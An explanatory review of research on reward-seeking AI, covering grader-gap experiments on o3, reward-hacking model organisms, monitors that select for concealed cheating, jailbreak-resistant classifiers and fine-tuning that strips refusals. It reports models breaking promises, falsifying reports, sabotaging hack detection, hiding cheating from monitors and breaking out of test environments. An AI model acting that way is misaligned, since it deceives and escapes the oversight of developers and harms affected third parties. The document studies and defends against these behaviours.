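### Changing what a model believes about its grader

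Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two kinds of policy. Their study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They reasoned that a reward-seeker should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change, and that a model committed to its developers' intentions should not. ("Belief" here means information in the model's weights that affects what it does.)

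They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards some behaviour f and another party, such as the developer, wants the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the two preferences are the other way round. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never how AI models respond, so the copies have no example to imitate. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers calculate

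grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, developer wants not-f) − rate of f (grader wants not-f, developer wants f).

For instance, f might be writing Python lists with comprehensions, a compact form, instead of loops. A policy that always follows the grader has a gap of +100 percentage points, one that always follows the developer has −100, and one that ignores both has zero. Because a behaviour that is already very common or very rare can't move far in percentage points, the researchers also report the gap as a difference in log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p.

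The documents need to describe a second party because a model may infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials with only one party in the documents, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, and started writing comprehensions. A model told only about its grader could likewise assume that users want what the grader wants.

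Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have taken far fewer resources, but capable models do not reliably treat such statements as true. When the researchers tried it, one model sided with the user because it predicted that graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users was reward-seeking.

### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairings of parties, three style choices and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

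On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader opposed. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between those two changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become better at absorbing documents or more responsive to authority in general. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and a task about keeping promises, but mixed on tasks built around ethical dilemmas and on longer programming exercises.

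Coding style has no moral importance, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts.

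| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Reading about a grader that rewards finishing barely changed its behaviour, as one would expect if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. Reading about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise in nine cases out of ten, against the leadership's stated wishes. A developer who saw only the copy that had read about the honesty grader could easily have concluded that the model was honest.

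In one attempt, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then worked out that a grader running unit tests would fail an honest answer. It then made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was clear, but the pattern in the rates doesn't depend on it. They also found a similar gap on a second task, in which the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying figures in a regulatory report.

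### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified the right party. On the other three sets of tasks, it did less well with the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. That is a reasonable explanation, but the method's clearest failure was still to overestimate reward-seeking.

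They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained to reward-hack. The figures are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three parties that opposed the grader.

| Model | Grader gap before reward-hacking training | Grader gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

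*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the shorter account on OpenAI's blog, adds that Redwood had judged the Kimi model to have absorbed reward hacking less deeply, so the method put the two models in the right order. The 33-point gap in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b also matters because OpenAI has released that model to the public.

In December 2026, the pseudonymous researcher vigji separately applied the method to Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found no increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model may be too small, or its training too short, to produce the effect, or the effect may depend on something particular to OpenAI's run. Until the reason is known, it would be a mistake to assume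 that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

Fine-tuning on documents can also have side effects. Hu, Wright and colleagues' *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports that training on documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to reward-hack can make the model do so more or less often. Comparing two copies of the model removes much of this problem, because both are trained on documents about graders. Some of it remains if the documents about a ruthless grader also differ in tone from those about an honest one.

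### What safety training changed

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so their behaviour doesn't show what the released model would do. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares the last of these checkpoints with the deployed o3. It measures how often each model's written reasoning refers to grading or oversight that the task doesn't mention, which the researchers call metagaming.

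| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in deployed o3 | Misconduct before | Misconduct in deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In the first test, safety training appears to have worked extremely well. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model now acts well for good reasons or has learned to leave its reasoning about graders out of what it writes. In the second test, both measures got worse. In the third, which gave the model an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

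Written reasoning is even weaker evidence if it affected the model's reward during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that let the reward function see about 8% of the reasoning of several Claude models during training. Such an error can teach a model to write reasoning that looks innocent. Researchers can look inside the model instead, and Højmark and colleagues describe two such results from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where the model wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Awareness of a grader isn't the same as seeking its approval, but the second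 result shows that the awareness affected what the model did.

### A model trained to please reward models

The graders in the o3 run were largely automatic checks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied the reward models used in RLHF. They wanted a model with a known hidden objective so that other researchers could practise finding the objective.

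They first trained a language model on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalise answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, using demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and filtered the other five out of this stage.

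The model also exploited those five, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. It even exploited biases first described to it in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which claimed that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of code. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a pointless code block. A policy that had learned only the 47 rewarded habits would not have done this, so training had strengthened a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly.

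The experiment shows that this tendency is possible but gives little evidence of how often it arises, because the researchers supplied the knowledge and rewarded the model for using it. A model outside the experiment could acquire similar knowledge from published research on reward models' actual biases.

A policy can learn to satisfy its grader even without reinforcement learning. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO on pairs in which one answer exploited many biases and the other few. The DPO-trained model also exploited the held-out biases, whereas models trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not. A developer who uses DPO to avoid a separate reward model may therefore still get a policy that aims for a high score from one.

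Both teams also trained their models to hide the objective. In Sheshadri and colleagues' replication, automated questioning almost never got the model to reveal it. In the original exercise, the three investigating teams with access to the model and its training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not.

### When cheating in training spreads

In these experiments the researchers set out to create a reward-seeker. Anthropic has also studied models that learn to cheat in the environments the company uses for real training. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes a model trained on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, which made up only 1% of the text in one stage of its training. One such trick was to make a test program exit early with a signal of success. The researchers then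 ran reinforcement learning on coding environments where these tricks worked, and the model learned to use them.

The model also began to misbehave in ways that no environment had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When researchers asked it to write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials (Hochberg, 2026, *Fixed or just hidden?*).

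Anthropic's researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent with software tools. The training improved its behavior in the kinds of situations that were graded and left much of its behavior elsewhere unchanged. More varied safety training helped, so the failure was partly due to the narrow range of situations covered in training. The released models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no misalignment on the same tests.

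In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger experiment. The researchers trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew were exploitable. They regard this as a plausible stand-in for a training run by a company that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training and then misbehaved more seriously in simulated tests. To obtain answers or a higher score, it attacked computer systems outside the exercise, interfered with its own grading, tried to get round safety monitoring and gave dangerous advice. Its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader. The version it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack, so the later training evidently caused the change. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cheating from that of a large amount of further reinforcement learning,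 but a matching run on repaired environments would.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misconduct couldn't raise the score. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. Its failure therefore differed from that of the 2025 model, which did attempt sabotage, and was harder to detect because ordinary alignment tests gave little indication that anything was wrong.

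This complicates the choice between a grader in training and one at deployment. A policy like Hacker-Opus might behave well most of the time when it sees no grader. If its developer added a visible monitor at deployment, the policy might behave even better, or it might start looking for ways to satisfy the monitor without being safe.

### Why a penalty can favour concealment

Hochberg, who works on evolution, argues that simply penalising a model when it is caught cheating in training can select for cheating that the monitor misses, much as the immune system can select for tumour cells it fails to recognise.

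In his model, an agent facing a task can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a concealed way. Success earns a reward of 1. Honest effort costs e, cheating costs k and concealing it costs a further c. A monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K, and the penalty removes the reward whenever it does. The average payoffs are then

- open cheating: 1 − d_O − k;
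- concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k;
- honest work: (1 − w)(1 − e), where w is the chance, in the agent's estimate, that nobody could solve the task honestly.

Suppose d_O is 0.9, d_K is 0.3, e is 0.3, k is 0.05 and c is 0.1.

| Action | No penalty | Penalty when caught | No reward for any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
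| Honest work, solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Honest work, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, open cheating earns the highest expected reward on every task. Adding a penalty makes honest work the best option on tasks the agent is confident it can solve, but concealed cheating is best once the agent thinks there is more than a 21% chance that the task is unsolvable. On tasks it knows to be unsolvable, the agent still cheats every time, but the share that the monitor flags falls from 90% to 30%, which looks to the developer like a large improvement. To prevent this, the monitor would have to catch more than 85% of concealed cheating.

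With these figures, a penalty of about 1.8 times the reward, on top of losing the reward, would remove the incentive for concealed cheating. In Hochberg's own example, the penalty has to exceed 8.7 times the reward. A developer can't work out the right amount without knowing how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

The argument assumes that effort and concealment lower the training reward, which they may not do in a real system. If concealment doesn't lower it, the argument gets stronger, because the penalty then favours concealed cheating whenever the monitor catches it less often than open cheating. The argument also assumes that the agent tries concealed cheating at least occasionally. If it does so very rarely at first, the penalty can seem to work for a long time, and in some of Hochberg's simulations concealed cheating had not spread by the end of training. The basic model also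 treats each level of confidence as if it had its own policy, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every task.

Unsolvable tasks are common enough to matter. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test with their safeguards off broke out of the test environment and entered another company's systems to look for answers. Hochberg reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. OpenAI has since begun to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task. In Hochberg's model, such a reward can displace concealed cheating if it is larger than the reward for cheating and the developer checks some of the reports. Checking too many reports discourages unsure agents from reporting, but they are more likely to give up on tasks they could have solved if the developer checks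 too few.

Experiments with penalties have had mixed results. Hochberg describes one in which a reasoning model, penalised whenever a monitor caught it cheating, kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions. *hacktrace* (2026) reports more success with a small coding model. Without a penalty, cheats made up 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. A penalty as large as the reward reduced this to 30–39%, and stronger penalties suppressed the cheating. The run lasted only 120 steps, so it may have ended before rare forms of cheating could spread.

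*RLVP* (2026) achieved nearly zero violations using demonstrations, rewards for compliance, and penalties only for actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command. This is consistent with Hochberg's argument, because a model can hardly hide such an action from a program that records every command. Much of what people mean by safety is harder to check. A reward model can miss a manipulative answer if the wording is unfamiliar, and a penalty based on its score would then favour that wording.

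### Repairing environments and permitting the hack

The last column of the payoff table shows why repairing an environment is better than penalising the cheating in it. If a trick no longer earns a reward, the policy gains nothing by concealing it. The 2025 Anthropic experiment supports this, since preventing reward hacking also prevented the wider misbehaviour. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about. If they find flaws by monitoring, the ones that remain will tend to be those their monitors can't detect.

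Even perfect environments would not necessarily stop reward-seeking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the part of o3's training they studied, yet reasoning about rewards and oversight increased. Thinking about the grader can also help a model score well when it does the task honestly, for instance by helping it guess which requirements the hidden tests will check. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend in a simple setting, where a model became more inclined during capabilities training to follow hints about reward over direct instructions.

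*Inoculation prompting* tries to limit what a model learns from cheating. During training, developers tell the model in its prompt that the hack is allowed, then remove this permission before deployment. The idea is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns to disregard instructions, and that giving it permission makes what it learns closer to obedience. In the 2025 experiment, this stopped the cheating from leading to wider misalignment, even though the model still cheated in training. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* recommends the method for cases where developers can't prevent every hack.

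This remedy targets the link between cheating and other misconduct, but may leave reward-seeking in place. A model permitted to exploit its grader still learns that the grader's score is worth pursuing. Højmark and colleagues describe the protection as partial and note that the remedy can still lead to undesirable behaviour.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a related method, in which developers give the model a relatively harmless motive for reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. When the model then hacks, training should strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one, as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam.

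### Confining what the model learns from cheating

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the model learn to cheat, but use a method called GRAFT to try to confine that learning to parameters they can delete.

1. The researchers add two sets of new neurons to every layer of the model, one to keep and one to discard. The original weights stay fixed.
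2. The model attempts tasks with both sets switched on, and a monitor looks for cheating. The monitor never changes the reward.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the neurons to discard, with double the usual strength. Otherwise it updates both sets.
4. In between, the model trains on separate tasks that it can't cheat on, using only the neurons to keep.
5. After training, the researchers delete the other set.

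The model has no incentive to conceal cheating, because flagged cheating keeps its reward. GRAFT uses the payoffs in Hochberg's "no penalty" column, where open cheating has a higher payoff than concealed cheating, and removes the result afterwards.

The researchers tested this on an arithmetic game with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, then return its solution and a program that tests the solution. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detects only the first of these.

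| Training method | Cheating by the final model |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Fake tests in most attempts |
| Penalty on flagged cheating | No fake tests; removes the rule in about 26% of attempts |
| GRAFT's added neurons, but no routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Nearly zero |

The penalty had the effect expected from Hochberg's argument, and changing its size made little difference. A developer relying on the same monitor would have concluded that the penalised model never cheated. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. It did as well as GRAFT in a version of the game where only half of the prompts allowed cheating. GRAFT also raised the share of problems the model solved honestly by about 16 percentage points over its starting level.

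GRAFT prevented even the kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. The model probably didn't learn them because fake tests already earned the full reward, so other tricks would have gained it nothing. That protection might fail if the undetected tricks worked on tasks where the detectable ones didn't. Attempts that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets of neurons, so the model could then learn such tricks in the set that is kept. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, acknowledges that the researchers have tried only small models and simple monitors.

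GRAFT also targets cheating, not the motive behind it. When a model reasons about its grader but then solves the problem honestly, there is no cheating for a monitor to flag, so training strengthens that reasoning in the neurons that GRAFT keeps. Measuring the grader gap before and after GRAFT deletes the other neurons would show whether the method also removes reward-seeking.

### How often current models cheat

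*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 44 versions of language models on coding tasks where one test contradicted the written rules, so a model could pass every test only by breaking the rules. The models cheated in 64.4% of cases. This figure doesn't describe ordinary use, because the models were under pressure and couldn't get a perfect score honestly.

Versions that cheated less still wrote correct code almost every time and told the user about the faulty test more often. Later versions also disclosed it more often, and Claude Opus 5 did so in every report. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) likewise described a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

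Serious incidents have continued despite this improvement. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

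Users benefit when a model cheats less, whatever the cause, but less cheating is ambiguous evidence about the model's motives. A model that cares about honesty and one that expects its grader to punish cheating would both cheat less. Open disclosure is somewhat better evidence, since it also exposes the model's own shortcuts. But developers have started to reward disclosure, so a model that seeks reward would learn to disclose too.

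### Evidence that a model is safe for its own sake

The most informative test puts safety and the grader in conflict. Suppose researchers fine-tune two copies of a policy, each on a different set of documents about the cleaning question. In one set, the grader rewards instructions for making toxic gas, and in the other it rewards safe explanations. Three policies might give the harmful answer at the following rates.

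| Policy | Grader rewards harm | Grader rewards safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe regardless of the grader | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Reward-seeking | 90% | 1% | 89 points |
| Harmful regardless of the grader | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Besides showing a gap of zero, the policy therefore has to stay safe in both copies. Researchers also have to confirm that it recalled the documents about the grader, since a policy that did not recall them would pass too. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low on some of their tasks.

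Removing the grader from view is a limited test of whether a policy has learned safety, because Hacker-Opus behaved well without a visible grader, as a truly safe policy would. The two would behave differently if a believable grader rewarded harm and the policy could see that refusing would lose points.

Developers can also keep a monitor that they never use in training or in choosing which version to release. With the made-up detection rates in the payoff example above, penalising cheating on unsolvable tasks cut the training monitor's flags from 90% to 30%. An independent monitor that catches 80% of concealed cheating would still flag 80% of attempts, and the difference would show that the model had learned to hide its cheating. If cheating had stopped, both figures would fall to zero. The comparison works only if the second monitor doesn't miss the same kinds of cheating as the first,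 and if developers don't start training against it once it finds something.

Evidence from inside the model would help where behaviour is ambiguous. If researchers suppressed a policy's representation of its grader and the policy still refused to explain how to make toxic gas, the refusal would not depend on expecting a reward. Training history also matters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use it to find out whether safe conduct spread together with reasoning about graders or independently of it.

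A good first step would be to run Højmark and colleagues' honesty test on o3 before and after safety training, using the same documents. This would show whether the training reduced the 78-point gap or only taught the model that graders now reward honesty.

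## Which safeguards survive attack, retraining and new rules

Once a developer releases a policy, other people write its prompts, and some retrain it or use it for work the developer never tested. They can also weaken any grader that runs alongside the policy, but a change that disables one safeguard may leave the other intact.

### Hostile prompts

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two graders that Anthropic built to protect its safety-trained Claude models. One checks the user's prompt and the other checks the answer as the policy generates it. To train them, the researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model then generated examples of both kinds, which the researchers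 paraphrased, translated and altered in other ways.

After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Like the cost model in Safe RLHF, this classifier has a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable answers. The system shows any answer that stays below the threshold, whereas best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning search for the best score.

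Users can still search for the classifier's errors by trying one prompt after another. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 14 attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once. Sharma and colleagues therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field, because someone making a weapon would need many correct answers.

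The classifiers' thresholds were set to catch as many attacks as possible while raising the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points in a set of ordinary multi-turn chats. Safety training alone blocked 14% of attacks held back from training, while the system with classifiers blocked over 95%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation required by 23.7%. The 14% figure is a poor guide to how safety training handles ordinary harmful requests, because the test used only disguised requests that had worked on a model without safety training.

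An earlier prototype faced about 183 active human attackers for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time and a safety-trained model 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Safety training probably made little difference here because the attackers had already reworded their questions to get past the classifiers. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of the whole project, reports that a bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

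That generation judged prompts and answers separately, so it could miss an exchange in which each half looked harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a classifier that judges both together. To reduce computation, they had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier. They later reduced it further by replacing the small classifier with a probe, a very simple grader that uses the policy's own internal activations.

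| System | Computing cost, relative to the first generation | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

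The saving in computation is very large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the first-generation system's rate in this comparison was only 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort.

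In all these tests, the classifiers protected models that already had safety training. The results therefore show how much a classifier adds to a policy with safety training, but not how well it would work with a policy without it.

### What later fine-tuning undoes

Fine-tuning can remove trained refusals altogether, because it changes the weights that produce them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation. The researchers found that models with and without safety training gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of harmful answers, but similar probabilities to the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the version without safety training begin with a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to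 between 2% and 16%, depending on the refusal's wording.

A model can therefore become much safer in ordinary tests without much change to the rest of its behaviour. Suppose someone asks for instructions to make a toxic gas. Before safety training, the model begins by agreeing 90% of the time, and after agreeing it gives the instructions 90% of the time, so it gives them in 81% of cases. If training reduces the first figure to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the instructions in 0.09% of cases. Anything that makes the model begin by agreeing again will also bring back the instructions.

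RLHF does little to prevent this because the reward model scores only what the policy generates. If the policy almost always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful continuation for the reward model to penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reason, which applies to supervised training and DPO. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training tends to finish it. In supervised training, the push towards a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so a nearly certain token has little effect on the weights. The researchers prove that learning then concentrates on the opening of the refusal. In the two Llama models they measured, however, p levelled off at around 0.5, so later tokens should still have a considerable effect. This helps explain why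 training tends to be shallow, but not why a model would fail completely to learn anything deeper.

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate less, and the increase varied by model. Training on summaries of conversations raised the rate to 23.4% for Llama but only from 1.8% to 2.0% for Google's Gemma.

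A later study, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect from harmless data. It started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that gave no harmful answers on the test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 86% of the requests. This fine-tuning was heavy, with five passes over the data and changes to every weight, and it lowered one Llama version's score on a general knowledge test from 66% to 52%. With LoRA, a lighter method that restricts how the weights can change, the models gave harmful answers between 0.1% and 24.5% of the time, and this range rose to between 17% and 59% with 5,000 examples. A company that adapts a model for customer service could therefore remove much of the model's safety training by accident, but the risk depends heavily on how the company fine-tunes it.

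Ten examples of safe behaviour repaired the damage from the 100-example fine-tuning, bringing the rate back to zero. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one as it began its answer, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. The damaged model still carried a signal that the request called for refusal, but the signal no longer controlled the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise finds signs of harm in a model's internal state far into an answer.

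These results concern refusals in small models trained by supervised learning or DPO. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that locating the parts of a network responsible for refusal doesn't show that all of a model's safety is a filter added at the end. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits may last better, although the fine-tuning experiment that suggested this lacked a matched comparison.

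Researchers have also tried to make refusals depend less on the first words of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. After such an opening, the model went on to give a harmful answer 3–5% of the time, down from 42–57%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an explicit assessment of the request before it answers, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues for starting safety training earlier, during the initial training on raw text.

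An outside classifier has its own weights, so fine-tuning the policy doesn't change it. A probe is less secure because it reads the policy's activations, which fine-tuning changes. Guo and colleagues' results give some hope that the signals a probe needs would survive, but a developer would have to check this after each round of fine-tuning.

### Who holds the weights

An outside grader protects people only while someone runs it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the grader out without any technical skill. Trained refusals come with the weights, so they protect people even when the person running the model has taken no safety measures.

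| What an outsider can do | Outside classifier | Trained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts to the developer's service | Keeps running | Keep working, but many disguised requests succeed |
| Fine-tune the model through that service | Keeps running, if the developer applies it to customised models | Can fail, even after harmless training |
| Download the weights | Absent unless the user adds one | Present until fine-tuning removes them |

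A developer that runs the fine-tuning service can also protect the refusals. Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of an answer. With this limit, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, and performance on harmless tasks stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The method doesn't stop someone who has the weights and wants a harmful model, because they can fine-tune without the limit.

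For openly released models, trained refusals are the better of two weak protections against deliberate misuse. They are more useful for the many people who download a model with no wish to misuse it, especially those who add a few safety examples to their own training data.

Even a developer that keeps its weights private has to run the grader correctly. During tests of Anthropic's prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens before stopping.

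### New rules and new settings

Rules are easier to change in a separate grader. To apply a new set of rules on chemical weapons, Anthropic's researchers generated new examples and trained new classifiers, without retraining the policy. But editing the rules alone may not be enough, because the configurable reward model described earlier kept flagging most responses after researchers deleted the rule against them.

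The case for separate safeguards is strongest for machines that act in the physical world. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a safety layer that every command must pass through before a robot moves. A decision gate checks whether a plan makes sense, and would reject one that puts a soft toy on a hot stove. An action gate checks the robot's movements, for example by keeping its arm away from people. Developers can test and replace each gate without retraining the robot's main model.

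Kim and colleagues argue against relying on the model alone for safety. They accept that RLHF and Constitutional AI improve a model's typical behaviour, but argue that even a well-trained model will meet hazards its training didn't cover, and that nothing will then stop a bad decision from reaching the motors.

This is a good argument for some outside check, but it supports the action gate much better than the decision gate. A program can measure the distance to a person without understanding what the robot is trying to do. Recognising that a plan is unsuitable takes general knowledge, so the decision gate will often be another large model, which can misjudge an unfamiliar hazard as the first one did.

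Kim and colleagues support their case with scenarios rather than experiments. One scenario shows how a separate gate can make things worse. A robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot while it is still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues propose that the gates share information, so that the robot keeps a metre away from the child instead of the usual 30 centimetres and puts the pan down somewhere else. A robot may have no way to stop that is as safe as a chatbot's refusal usually is.

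*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies similar ideas to conversation. An observer model checks proposed replies against written rules, which developers can change without retraining the model that writes the replies. The researchers have used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. The system follows the whole conversation because a support agent can drift into giving bad advice even if no single reply breaks a rule. The researchers offer no formal guarantee, since the observer must estimate how a person feels and interpret social norms.

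### Harm that depends on permission

A safeguard that checks only the text cannot detect some harms. Suppose a school asks an AI agent to restock its cleaning cupboard, and the agent orders £400 of supplies. The order is fine if the school approved £500 but a breach of trust if it approved £50, and its text is the same in both cases.

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) generalize from cases like this. They argue that refusal training suits harmful text, because the harm is in the words, but that an action's safety depends on whether the user granted every permission it uses. It also depends on whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted document the agent read.

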